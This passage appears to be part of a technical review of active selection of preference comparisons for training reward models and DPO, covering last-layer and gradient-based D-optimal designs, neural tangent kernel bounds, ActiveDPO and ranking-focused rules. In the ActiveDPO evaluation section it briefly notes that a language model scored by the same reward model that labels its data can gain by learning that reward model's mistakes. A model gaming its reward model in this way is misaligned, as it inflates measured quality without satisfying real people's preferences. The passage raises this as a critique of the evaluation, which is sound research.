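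One experiment tested the algorithms where the linearity assumption holds, using comparisons built from image features and labels simulated with a logistic model. It used 384 features and 65,536 pairs. ADPO's largest error was no higher than that of any baseline, including random labelling and APO. ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 labels to match the largest error of random labelling with 32,768.

Kveton and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2 and Phi-3 on 5,000 pairs from Nectar, with 4,096 features. ADPO+ gave the best likelihood and the widest margin between preferred and rejected responses, and ADPO was among the top three of the five methods at larger budgets. Accuracy showed the least clear pattern, which they think is because many of the responses were about equally good. The small pool may also have hidden differences between the methods, because at the larger budgets of around 4,000 labels,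 every method had trained on most of the 5,000 pairs used to compute the results.

Like the bound for ODPO, the theorem gives no useful guarantee at this scale. With 4,096 features and 4,096 labels, $d/\sqrt n$ is 64, but the error cannot exceed 2 when $\beta = 1$.

The linear assumption is also less accurate for DPO than for a reward model. A language model produces a response one token at a time, and the probabilities at each step have their own normalising constant, which depends on the last layer's weights. These constants no longer cancel once two responses diverge, so the log-odds would be nonlinear in the last layer's weights even if every lower layer were frozen. The last layer also has a separate weight vector for each token in the vocabulary, whereas the approximation has a single $\theta$.

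With DPO, a design based only on last-layer features can get the direction of a label's effect wrong. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one comparison changes the rewards of other responses. In an ordinary reward model, the change depends on the last-layer features. In DPO, it also depends on the particular tokens, so training can lower the reward of a response that is close in meaning to the preferred one but uses different words, even though the features alone would predict an increase.

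### Are embeddings already close to linear features?

Shen and colleagues conjecture that last-layer designs succeed because the embeddings are already close to linear features. The small network would then have little left to learn, and the theory for fixed features would almost apply. They also note that the method depends on well-trained embeddings, and that the embeddings that capture human values may differ from those best for generating text.

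Sun and colleagues compared small networks on frozen embeddings with fully trained language-model reward models, using the same two datasets and simulated annotators. On Harmless, the frozen embeddings did as well as a fine-tuned Gemma 2B. On Helpful, they did worse, and the fine-tuned model gained more from extra labels and from more accurate ones. When labels were few or very noisy, the frozen embeddings matched or beat the fine-tuned model.

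Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They trained reward models from Gemma 2B on either 40,000 or 400,000 preference comparisons and measured accuracy on comparisons held back from training.

| Training comparisons | Frozen features, nonlinear network on top | Whole network fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
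| 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.8% |
| 400,000 | 63.8% | 72.1% |

The model with frozen features did not improve when trained on ten times as many labels. The likely cause is that the features can't express part of what people prefer, even with a nonlinear network on top. Label noise can't explain the result, because more labels would have averaged it out. A linear model on the same features would be at least as limited.

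The conjecture therefore looks too strong as a general claim, although it may be close enough to the truth when labels are scarce. A reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons makes large errors from noise anyway, and freezing the features limits them. Careful selection also matters most when there are few labels. With tens of thousands of labels, developers have good reason to fine-tune the whole network, and they then need to know how much the features change.

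### How far do the features move?

Researchers often measure this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two sets of representations of the same inputs. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare each layer of a language model before and after fine-tuning. A CKA of exactly 1 means the new features are at most a rotated, rescaled and shifted copy of the old ones, so the D-optimal design for those responses is the same. But a low value doesn't prove that the design is out of date, because stretching the features in one direction lowers CKA without changing which design is best.

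The available measurements come from other kinds of model, and they show the largest changes near the output, where these designs take their features. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) found that, after fine-tuning, the later layers of the language model ALBERT were highly dissimilar to every layer of the original model. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared two versions of a model that controls robots, one trained to output discrete tokens and the other continuous movements, and found that they differed mainly in the last third of the network.

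That comparison is also somewhat encouraging, because four models with the same type of output but different training tasks were much more alike, with similarities of 0.973 to 0.992 near the output. If reward models behave the same way, most of the change in features may happen when a language model first gets a reward layer, and later rounds of labels may change them much less. But these similarities are between average activations, which can agree even when the features of individual inputs differ.

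Yang and colleagues give a reason to expect the network's features to change a lot early in training. The new reward layer starts with random weights, and training can distort the pretrained features to suit those weights. To limit this, they keep training the network to generate text while it learns the rewards. This raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 72.1% to 73.2% with 400,000 training comparisons, and from 68.8% to 71.5% with 40,000. It might also keep a D-optimal batch useful for longer, although they did not test methods for choosing comparisons.

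Optimal-design methods depend on these features staying roughly the same, at least from one round to the next. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues note that the quality of such local approximations "has not been fully studied".

### The choice of data affects which features emerge

A batch of labels also affects what the lower layers learn. The determinant does not account for this because it measures only how precisely the labels estimate the weights on existing features.

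In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) study this kind of influence in a model simple enough for exact results. The true reward is a function of a single number $u$, a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights define a hidden direction, which a network with one hidden layer has to find. The inputs are normally distributed, and each label is the true reward plus bounded noise. Training weights each example by $e^{y/\beta_1}$, where $y$ is its label, so high-reward examples count more, especially when $\beta_1$ is small.

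Their theorem covers, for example, the reward $-u^4 + 6u^2 - 3$, which has equal peaks at $u \approx \pm 1.73$. It is uncorrelated with $u$, $u^2$ and $u^3$, so a network that starts with random weights gets almost no signal about the hidden direction. Weighting the examples creates a correlation with $u^2$. For $d$ inputs, this reduces the number of examples needed to start finding the direction from order $d^3$ under ordinary training to order $d$, ignoring logarithms. With 100 inputs, that is a factor of about 10,000, ignoring constants. If the weighting is too strong, training concentrates on a few misleading examples before the network has found the direction.

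These weights depend on the label, but a D-optimal rule has to choose pairs before seeing their labels. The theorem also covers numerical scores rather than comparisons. For these reasons, it can't be used to predict whether D-optimal selection speeds up or slows down feature learning. It does show that how heavily each example is weighted can determine whether a network learns a feature within a realistic budget. Higuchi and colleagues point out that theories with fixed features, including that of Scheid and colleagues, don't address this problem.

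### Checking an old batch under the new features

A developer can measure how much efficiency a design has lost through retraining without buying new labels. The developer runs the labelled pairs and the candidate pool through the new network to update every $z$ and $\hat p$. Let $M$ be the old batch's information matrix per label, computed with the updated values, and $M^*$ the matrix for the best design under the new features. The old batch's efficiency is $(\det M/\det M^*)^{1/d}$.

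There is also a lower bound that doesn't require finding the new best design. Let $v_{\max}$ be the largest prediction variance in the pool, $\hat p(1-\hat p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z$, calculated with the old batch's matrix. The geometric mean of the eigenvalues of $M^{-1}M^*$ cannot exceed their arithmetic mean, so

$$\left(\frac{\det M^*}{\det M}\right)^{1/d} \le \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M^{-1}M^*)}{d} \le \frac{v_{\max}}{d}.$$

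The second step holds because the trace is an average of prediction variances over the best design's labels, so the old batch's efficiency is at least $d/v_{\max}$. With 64 features and a largest variance of 128, the efficiency is at least 50%, and the developer would need at most twice as many labels as with the best design. In the second row of the earlier table, $d = 1$ and the largest variance is $9/4$, so the bound is 44%, which equals the exact efficiency.

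One unusual pair can make $v_{\max}$ very large, so a poor bound is a reason to compute the new design but doesn't prove that the old one has failed. The bound also requires $M$ to be invertible, which takes at least as many labelled pairs as features. It is also worth comparing the determinant for the old D-optimal batch with that for a random batch of the same size. If the old batch no longer has the larger determinant, it has lost its advantage by this measure. None of these calculations can test whether the true reward is linear in the new features.

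If the check shows a large loss, the developer can recompute the old labels' information under the new features before choosing the next batch. In *Neural Linear Bandits*, Zahavy and Mannor (2019) describe earlier work on bandit problems, which involve repeated choices with uncertain payoffs, that stored all the data and recomputed the features after every training phase. For systems that can't store everything, they instead look for a new matrix that reproduces the old prediction variances. This is exact only if both sets of features can express the reward linearly and the matrices involved are invertible, and they admit that these conditions may be unrealistic. Preference datasets are small enough to store, so recomputing is the better choice for reward models.

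Alternatively, a developer could stop the features from changing partway through labelling. They would spend part of the budget on labels for randomly chosen comparisons, fine-tune the whole network on them, freeze everything below the last layer, and use D-optimal design to choose the remaining comparisons. Higuchi and colleagues analyse training in a similar order, fitting the final layer on fresh data after fixing the layer below. The fixed-feature guarantee applies to the last layer if the developer fits it only to labels collected after the freeze and the reward is linear in the frozen features. However, those later labels can no longer improve the features.

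## Do designs built on the whole network's gradients restore the guarantee?

Gradient-based designs restore the guarantee in theory, but only for networks that are far wider than any in use and whose features hardly change during training. Last-layer designs treat the lower layers as fixed, while gradient-based designs replace the whole network with a linear approximation whose features are the derivatives of the reward with respect to every parameter. A developer can compute these features before collecting any labels.

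### A linear model with one feature per parameter

Let $r_\theta(A)$ be the reward that a network with parameters $\theta$ gives to response A, and let $\theta_0$ be the parameters before training. If training moves them only a little, then

$$r_\theta(A) \approx r_{\theta_0}(A) + g(A)^\top(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where the gradient $g(A)$ lists the derivatives of the reward at $\theta_0$. This first-order expansion exists for any smooth network. The predicted gap between A and B is its starting value plus $z^\top(\theta - \theta_0)$, with $z = g(A) - g(B)$. The starting value is known, so fitting the model becomes logistic regression again, with the parameter change as the unknown weights.

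The gradient contains the last-layer features, which are the derivatives with respect to the last layer's weights, plus a feature for each parameter in the lower layers. A toy example is the network $r = a(x+u)^2$, where $x$ is the length code from earlier, $u$ is a lower-layer parameter and $a$ is the last-layer weight. It starts at $a = 1$ and $u = 1/2$.

| Response | Last-layer feature, $(x+u)^2$ | Derivative for $u$, $2a(x+u)$ | Reward at the start | Reward at $a=-2$, $u=-1/4$ |
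|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | 0.25 | −1 | 0.25 | −3.125 |
| medium | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| long | 2.25 | 3 | 2.25 | −1.125 |

Short and medium have the same last-layer feature, so a last-layer design never selects that pair. Their gradient features differ by $(0, 2)$, so a gradient-based design can select it.

The last column reproduces the curved reward from the earlier example, apart from a constant. Moving to those parameters raises medium's lead over short from 0 to 3. The expansion predicts a change of $-1.5$. Its sign is wrong because the derivative with respect to $u$ depends on $a$, which changes sign during the move.

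### Why width keeps the expansion accurate

In a wide network, many small changes can add up to a large one. Consider a network with $m$ hidden units,

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth function. To change the reward by about 1, each unit needs to shift its weights by only about $1/\sqrt m$, since $m$ contributions of size $1/\sqrt m \times 1/\sqrt m$ add up to 1. The second-order error in each unit is proportional to the square of its shift, which is $1/m$. Adding up $m$ such errors and dividing by $\sqrt m$ leaves a total of about $1/\sqrt m$. A sufficiently wide network can therefore fit its labels while its gradient features stay almost where they started.

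If the initial weights are random, the inner product $g(A)^\top g(B)$ also approaches a fixed value as the width grows. Jacot and colleagues introduced this limit in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) explains how it relates to Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. An infinitely wide network trained on numerical labels with squared error makes the same predictions as the mean of a Gaussian process with this kernel. The process also gives a variance for each prediction. As in the linear model, this variance depends on the labelled inputs but not on the labels.

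### More parameters than labels

The plain determinant can't rank designs when the network has more parameters than labels. Each label adds one term $zz^\top$ to the information matrix, so $N$ labels give it a rank of at most $N$. Some direction in parameter space therefore has no information, and the determinant is zero for every design.

The usual remedy is a ridge term, a positive number $\rho$ added to each diagonal entry. It acts as a prior belief that each parameter will stay near its starting value. The log-determinant, measured relative to the prior alone, is then

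$$\log\det\Big(I + \frac1\rho\sum_i z_i z_i^\top\Big) = \log\det\Big(I + \frac1\rho K\Big), \qquad K_{ij} = z_i^\top z_j.$$

The matrix $K$ has one row per label, so 50 labels require only a 50-by-50 determinant, however large the network is. If the labels are numerical and the prior variance is $1/\rho$ times the noise variance, half the log-determinant is the information gain of a Gaussian process, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward function, measured by entropy.

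Suppose there are three features, two labels and a ridge of $\rho = 1$. Labelling the differences $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ gives a determinant of 4, while labelling the nearly identical $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,0.1,0)$ gives 3.02. Without the ridge, both determinants would be zero.

The Kiefer-Wolfowitz argument still works, with one change. Under the best continuous design, the largest variance $z^\top(M_N + \rho I)^{-1}z$ in the pool equals $d_{\text{eff}}/N$, where

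$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_j \frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j + \rho}$$

and the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of $M_N$. This effective dimension replaces the number of features. A direction counts almost fully if the labels carry much more information about it than the prior does, and hardly at all if they carry much less. If three eigenvalues are 100, 10 and 1 times $\rho$ and another thousand are 0.001 times $\rho$, the 1,003 features have an effective dimension of about 3.4.

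However, with the ridge, rescaling the features can change the best design. Without it, rescaling has no effect, which is one of the determinant's main attractions. If the first choice is between the differences $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, the ridge design selects the second, but dividing the second feature by ten makes it select the first. The relative sizes of a network's gradients therefore affect the design.

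### An error bound for neural comparisons

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, turn these ideas into a bound for preference data. A dueling bandit is a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one a person prefers. Their reward model is a fully connected network with $L$ layers of width $m$, and they train it to minimise

$$-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^N \log p_\theta(\text{winner}_i \succ \text{loser}_i) + \frac\lambda2\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2,$$

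which penalises movement away from the starting parameters. They assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that true rewards lie between $-1$ and 1. Write $w$ for the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ over the pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the predicted gap is then at most

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{\tilde d + 2\log(1/\delta)}}{w} + B\sqrt{\frac\lambda w} + 1\right)\sqrt{z^\top V^{-1}z} \;+\; \varepsilon$$

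for every pair. Here $z$ is the gradient difference at $\theta_0$ divided by $\sqrt m$, and $V$ is the sum of $zz^\top$ over the labels plus a ridge of $\lambda/w$. The product has the same two factors as in the linear proofs. The extra term $\varepsilon$ is the error of the linear approximation, and it shrinks roughly as $m^{-1/6}$.

The bound rests on three steps.

1. With far more parameters than responses, some parameter change makes the linear approximation match the true reward exactly on every response considered. This requires a kernel matrix with no zero eigenvalue, which rules out identical inputs. The constant $B$ limits how large the scaled parameter change can be.
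2. The penalty keeps the trained network close to its start. Before training, every predicted gap is zero and the loss is $(N\log 2)/m$. Training can only lower it, so the parameters move a total distance of at most $\sqrt{2N\log 2/(m\lambda)}$, which shrinks as the network widens.
3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each label's noise averages zero even after conditioning on earlier answers. The bound therefore holds when those answers influence the choice of pairs.

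The first step makes the problem realizable, but some rewards can still be hard to learn. If $n$ responses have rewards that fit the kernel badly, $B$ can be as large as $\sqrt{2n/\lambda_0}$, where $\lambda_0$ is the kernel matrix's smallest eigenvalue. A poor fit that would cause bias in a linear model therefore widens the error bound here.

The first factor does not depend directly on the size of the network. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019) had already used an effective dimension for numerical rewards, because applying linear theory directly would make the bound grow with the number of parameters. Verma and colleagues define their effective dimension, $\tilde d$, as a log-determinant over all the pairs that could be chosen during the experiment. For the 1,003 eigenvalues above, the log-determinant is 8.7 instead of 3.4. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020) relates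 the same kind of log-determinant to a Gaussian process, where it is at most twice the largest possible information gain.

Verma and colleagues assume that $\tilde d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, which they need for the average loss per round to approach zero. In *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022), the best general upper bound on the kernel's information gain grows as $T^{(d-1)/d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. This is at least as fast as $\sqrt T$ with two or more inputs, and almost proportional to $T$ with 768. The eigenvalues of a real pool may fall much faster than in this worst case, but a developer would have to compute the log-determinant to check.

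The bound is loose even when the effective dimension is small. If $\tilde d = 10$, $\delta = 5\%$ and no response wins more than 88% of the time, the first term in the brackets alone is 38. The true gap can't exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative until the pair's variance falls below 0.003. With $\lambda = 1$ and a gradient difference of length 1, that takes about 350 labels on the pair itself, or equivalent evidence from other pairs.

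### How wide is wide enough?

Verma and colleagues list conditions on the network's width, and the strictest require it to grow as the fourteenth power of the number of labels. With 100 labels, two layers, $\lambda = 1$ and the unspecified constant also set to 1, these conditions require more than $10^{33}$ units per layer. Their experiments use a network with two hidden layers of 50 units each.

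Those experiments depart from the theorem in other ways. The penalty pulls the parameters towards zero instead of towards $\theta_0$, and the algorithm recomputes the gradients as training proceeds. One of the simulated rewards, $10(x^\top\theta)^2$ with five inputs, averages about 5.6, well above the assumed limit of 1. The neural methods clearly beat linear ones on these curved rewards, which supports using a network but does not test the bound.

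The required width is still enormous in a more careful calculation, so a loose proof might not fully explain it. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives this calculation for the simpler case of a two-layer network with numerical labels, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the whole theorem, including the constants. The theorem requires a width of about 2.5 to 5.4 quadrillion for 16 training points and 10 to 55 quadrillion for 32. The smallest of these widths is about 200 billion times the 12,288 inputs to GPT-3's last layer.

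These widths are sufficient, but smaller networks could also behave almost linearly. Wenger and colleagues measured how much the gradients change when the parameters move a distance that the theory allows for training, and compared the change with the limit in a theorem about fast training. For a two-layer network and 16 data points, the change exceeded the limit even at a width of ten million. For an image classifier, the change was many orders of magnitude above the limit, and adding data made this worse. They also tested algorithms that use the kernel to decide what to explore, and the theory did not lead to better ones.

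### A faster rate with a hidden condition

*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same bound to choose which comparisons to label. Its algorithm, Neural-ADB, picks the prompt with the most uncertain pair of responses, as APO does, but doesn't necessarily label that pair. It pairs the response that has the highest predicted reward with a rival that is either promising or uncertain, so it concentrates labels near the top of the ranking instead of maximising a determinant.

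They prove that the reward lost at the worst prompt falls as $\sqrt{\tilde d/T}$ after $T$ labels, about $\sqrt{\tilde d}$ times better than earlier algorithms. The proof bounds every pair's variance using the smallest eigenvalue of $V$, which must grow in proportion to $T$ to give this rate. But $V$ has a row for every parameter, so if the parameters outnumber the labels, the labels give no information about some direction in parameter space, and the smallest eigenvalue stays at the ridge value. The width condition in the same theorem guarantees that the parameters outnumber the labels, so the two requirements conflict.

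The actual variances may still fall, because the pairs in the pool may hardly vary in the unmeasured directions. In simulations with 20 inputs, ten responses per prompt and another network of width 50, the version of Neural-ADB that uses upper confidence bounds had the lowest average loss on all of the curved rewards and the smallest worst-case loss on almost all of them.

### ActiveDPO in theory and as run

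*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) applies gradient features to language models, treating the reward implied by DPO as the neural reward. In each round, the algorithm repeatedly picks the pair with the largest $z^\top V^{-1}z$ and adds it to $V$ before picking the next. This is the greedy D-optimal rule without the factor $p(1-p)$. Updating $V$ within the batch avoids the redundant choices that the practical version of APO can make.

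Their Proposition 1 extends the bound of Verma and colleagues to gradients at the current parameters instead of the initial ones. The proof relies on the two sets of gradients being almost the same in a wide enough network. Recomputing the gradients is useful only if they have changed, but the proposition no longer applies if they have changed much.

| | Proposition 1 | ActiveDPO as run |
|---|---|---|
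| Network | fully connected, extremely wide | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B |
| Starting parameters | random | pretrained, then fine-tuned on demonstrations |
| Training loss | penalises distance from the start | ordinary DPO loss |
| Features | gradients of all parameters | LoRA gradients, projected to 8,192 numbers |
| Scale of gradients | as computed, divided by $\sqrt m$ | unit length |
| Ridge term | only in the formal version | not in the stated selection rule |

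LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original weights and trains small additional matrices. Its gradients contain 1% to 2% as many numbers as the full model's, but for Llama-2-7B that is still about 70 to 140 million numbers per response. Lin and colleagues multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it to 8,192 numbers. At four bytes per number, the gradients of 3,000 responses then take up about 100 megabytes instead of roughly a terabyte.

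They justify this with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a random projection approximately preserves the lengths and inner products of a given set of vectors. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lemma is not enough when the formula contains an inverse. The paper studies $g^\top F^{-1}g'$, which researchers use to trace a model's predictions back to its training examples and which has the same form as the variance. If a projection merges a poorly measured direction with a well-measured one, the uncertainty about the first can disappear. The paper proves that the projection needs at least as many dimensions as the rank of $F$ if there is no ridge, and a number proportional to the effective dimension if there is one.

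With 50 labels per round, the rank can't reach 8,192 before round 164, so the projection is probably large enough for the pairs already labelled. This reasoning doesn't extend to candidate pairs. The theorems of Hu and colleagues require at least one of the two gradients in the formula to lie in the span of the training gradients, but the selection rule uses the candidate's gradient for both and favours candidates outside that span.

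Scaling each gradient to unit length changes the features more directly. If two responses have gradients $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, training would change their rewards by different amounts, so a label on the pair is informative. After scaling, both gradients are $(1, 0)$, and the pair has zero variance. Lin and colleagues introduce the scaling to remove a length-related bias, but they first say that the bias favours short responses and later that it favours long ones.

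### Results with simulated annotators

The experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and long answers to questions from the WebGPT dataset. In each round, the current language model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 candidate pairs. A public reward model, trained on human comparisons, labelled the 50 selected pairs. The language model then trained on them with DPO, and the same reward model scored its responses to 100 prompts.

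ActiveDPO generally achieved higher average rewards than random labelling, APO and APLP, which uses the difference between predicted rewards. This held for both tasks and all three language models, although on summaries with Llama-2-7B the methods achieved similar rewards by the last round. APLP did well with Gemma but worse than random labelling with Llama. ActiveDPO was also generally ahead in the last few rounds when the reward model compared the trained model's responses with the initial model's.

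The comparison with random labelling is fairer than the one with APO. Lin and colleagues ran APO in its original form, which doesn't generate new responses as the model improves, so its disadvantage may come from older responses as well as from its choice of pairs. The same reward model also labels the pairs and scores the language models' responses, so a language model can gain by learning the reward model's mistakes. The test measures how efficiently ActiveDPO learns a simulated annotator's preferences, which may differ from people's.

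Projecting the gradients to fewer than 8,192 dimensions made the results worse, and projecting to more did not improve them. Scaling the gradients helped Gemma on the WebGPT questions but made little difference on summaries, perhaps because summaries vary less in length.

Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to perform more similarly on larger models, and they expect little difference between methods on very noisy data. Both conditions are common when developers collect human labels for large language models. Lin and colleagues tested models of up to seven billion parameters, so the gains may not carry over to the systems where labels cost the most.

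They also fine-tuned two versions of Gemma on different demonstrations and trained each on three sets of comparisons. One set produced the highest win rate for the second version and the lowest for the first. They conclude that the choice of data should depend on the model. In the infinite-width theory, however, the kernel depends only on the architecture and the initialisation scheme, so the design would select the same pairs from the same pool for both versions. If different versions of Gemma need different pairs, that is a reason to use current gradients, but it is also evidence against the theory used to justify them.

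### The argument for transformers

Proposition 1 covers fully connected networks, but language models are transformers. Lin and colleagues argue that extending it requires two facts about very wide transformers: their kernel stays constant during training, and the trained network's predictions converge to those of the corresponding Gaussian process. Earlier work has established the first. Lin and colleagues cite experiments that support the second, but acknowledge that nobody has proved it in general and call this the main gap.

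Proving the second fact would complete the argument only in the limit of infinite width. It would not show how wide a transformer must be, and the width requirement is already the point at which the guarantee fails for simpler networks. They also cite research showing that large transformers can imitate good decision-making algorithms after training on examples of past decisions. That research concerns what a transformer can compute from its input and has little bearing on how far its parameters move during training.

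ActiveDPO cites its strong results as support for its assumptions. But its selection rule favours pairs whose gradients differ from those of pairs already labelled, and this variety could improve results even if the calculated variances were badly wrong.

### A guarantee for features that stay put

The theorems apply to networks whose features barely change during training, which is called lazy training. Such a network is a linear model with very many features, all fixed before the first label is collected. But neural networks are usually useful because they learn better features from data. Wenger and colleagues note that very wide networks can perform worse than ordinary ones, probably because they learn weaker representations.

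Fine-tuning a pretrained language model is more promising, because the model already has useful features and a few hundred labels might change its parameters only slightly. The expansion could then be accurate without assuming infinite width. Han and colleagues' result for smooth non-linear models similarly relies on the starting guess being close to the true parameters.

A developer can test this after each round of training without buying any labels. For a sample of pairs, the developer computes the expansion's predicted change, $z^\top(\theta-\theta_0)$, from the original gradients, before any projection or scaling, and compares it with the actual change in the network's predicted gap. In the toy network, the expansion predicted a change of $-1.5$, but the actual change was 3. When the two differ this much, the variances used to choose the pairs describe a different model from the one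 the developer trained.

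## Does a precise estimate of the weights give a better ranking or policy?

If the model is right, precise weights eventually give a correct ranking and a good language model, but aiming for precision can be a wasteful way to get either. Suppose response A is 3 units of reward better than B and the reward model puts the gap at 2. The estimate is off by 1, but the ranking is right. If A is 0.1 better and the model puts the gap at $-0.1$, the ranking is wrong even though the estimate is off by only 0.2. Even then, a developer who picks the higher-scored response loses only 0.1 units of reward.

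D-optimal design does not account for these consequences or give extra weight to the responses that the trained language model will produce. This is true even of Scheid and colleagues' design, although their theorem bounds the reward lost by picking the wrong response.

### Labels for rankings still in doubt

Zhao and Jun aim to predict the better response correctly for every pair in the pool. A prediction is correct whenever the error in the predicted gap is smaller than the true gap, so they choose the label shares $\xi$ that minimise

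$$\max_z \frac{\sqrt{z^\top H(\xi)^{-1} z}}{|\theta^\top z|},$$

where $H(\xi)$ is the information matrix per label, including the factor $p(1-p)$. Without the denominator, this would be G-optimality. With it, a pair with a gap of 0.1 needs a standard error ten times smaller than a pair with a gap of 1, and so about 100 times as much information.

The true gaps are unknown, so their practical rule works from estimates. It labels the pair with the largest value of

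$$D(z) - |\hat\theta^\top z|,$$

where $D(z)$ is half the width of the confidence interval for the gap. This is positive only if the interval contains zero, which means that the ranking is still in doubt.

Suppose the predicted gap is 1.5 ± 1.2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.8 for another. The rule gives the first pair a value of $-0.3$ and the second 0.6, so it chooses the second for labeling. APO would choose the first because its interval is wider, and so would the greedy D-optimal rule, even though that pair's ranking is already settled.

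Zhao and Jun say that D- and G-optimal designs depend only on the widths of the intervals, not their locations. That is slightly too strong for the weighted D-optimal rule, because the factor $p(1-p)$ gives more weight to pairs with small predicted gaps. In this example the factor is 0.15 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second, and this difference is too small to change the choice.

They prove how much this can matter in a simple case. Each of $d$ pairs gives information about a different weight. All the gaps equal 1 except the last, which is a much smaller $\epsilon$. APO's rule spreads the labels almost evenly, so every pair receives roughly as many as the hardest one needs, and the total grows as $d/\epsilon^2$. The new rule stops labelling a pair once its ranking is clear, so its total grows as $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With $d = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the totals are about 1,000 and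 110 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The theorem concerns APO's rule, but a D-optimal design does no better here. The determinant is the product of the ten shares times factors the experimenter can't change, so equal shares maximise it.

The better response in the near-tied pair wins only 52.5% of the time. With the constants from the proof, ranking that pair correctly with 95% confidence takes about 57,000 labels, and the ratio between the two totals is still about nine. If the developer doesn't mind getting this pair wrong, ten labels are enough under either rule, ignoring those constants. The saving is large only if the developer wants every near-tie in the right order.

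Zhao and Jun also give an algorithm with a guarantee for any pool. When the true gaps are bounded, the main term in its label count is close to the minimum that any method needs. But unlike the greedy rule, the algorithm starts with a warm-up batch, which would take about 1.9 million labels in the ten-pair example.

### Early gains and a late stall

One experiment tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, using a linear reward model fitted to frozen features from Gemma 2. Labels were requested in batches of 50, and the results were averaged over 50 random splits of the data. The greedy rule was ahead throughout. D-optimal selection improved accuracy quickly at first, then stalled. Choosing the pairs closest to a tie started slowly but eventually nearly caught up with the greedy rule.

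Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal selection being non-adaptive and ignoring the labels it has collected. But their formula recalculates $p(1-p)$ from the current weights after each batch, so it does use those labels. A likelier reason, which also motivates their own rule, is that late in the process D-optimal selection still uses labels on pairs whose intervals are wide but whose ranking is no longer in doubt. Another possible reason is that preferences are not linear in Gemma's features, in which case more precise weights would stop helping at some point.

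In a second test, each reward model picked the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models evaluated the picks. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives on average at each of three budgets. Its lead over D-optimal selection was among the smaller leads, and some of the confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero. One would expect this if many of the extra rankings the greedy rule gets right are near-ties, where a wrong choice makes little difference.

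Labeling only near-ties can also work badly. In a simulation with 100 pairs and 15 features, the 40 hardest pairs all shared one direction besides that of the true weights. Choosing the pairs closest to a tie put most of the labels on those pairs and left many easy pairs uncertain. This method did much worse than every other. The interval width in Zhao and Jun's rule prevents this problem.

If the goal is only to find the best option, even fewer rankings need to be right. *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) studies this problem for language-model policies with linear scores. Its theorem suggests concentrating labels on the comparisons that best separate the top policy from the others.

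### Which errors change the policy?

A policy, in this setting, is a language model regarded as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Developers usually train it to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best policy is then

$$\pi^*(A) \propto \pi_0(A)\, e^{r(A)/\beta}.$$

Han and colleagues work out how the choice of comparisons affects the shortfall from this optimum after DPO training. Their argument has three steps:

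1. At the optimum, a small parameter error $\delta$ has no first-order effect on the objective. The loss is at most a constant times $\delta^\top I \delta$, where $I$ is the policy's Fisher matrix, which measures how much the response probabilities change when the parameters do.
2. With $n$ labels, the covariance of $\delta$ is roughly proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}/n$, where $\Sigma$ is the design's information matrix per label without the factor $p(1-p)$.
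3. The expected loss is therefore of order $\mathrm{tr}(I\,\Sigma^{-1})/n$.

They prove an upper bound of this form for DPO and a lower bound for any method that estimates the policy from the same labels. Both bounds depend on the design and on $n$ in the same way, but their constants differ.

The trace gives more weight to errors that change what the language model is likely to say. The determinant can't, because $\det(I\,\Sigma^{-1}) = \det I \cdot \det \Sigma^{-1}$ and the design affects only the second factor. The D-optimal design is therefore the same for every policy. Rescaling the features leaves the design unchanged for the same reason, which was an advantage earlier but is a drawback when some directions matter more than others.

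Suppose there are two weights and two kinds of pair, each kind informative about a different weight, and the policy is 100 times as sensitive to squared errors in the first weight as in the second. If the two kinds get shares $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ of the comparisons, the trace is $100/\xi_1 + 1/\xi_2$. The last column shows the trace if the developer mistakenly swaps the two sensitivities.

| Shares | How chosen | Determinant | Trace | Trace if sensitivities are swapped |
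|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | D-optimal | 0.250 | 202 | 202 |
| 91%, 9% | smallest trace | 0.083 | 121 | 1,101 |
| 99%, 1% | in proportion to sensitivity | 0.010 | 202 | 10,101 |

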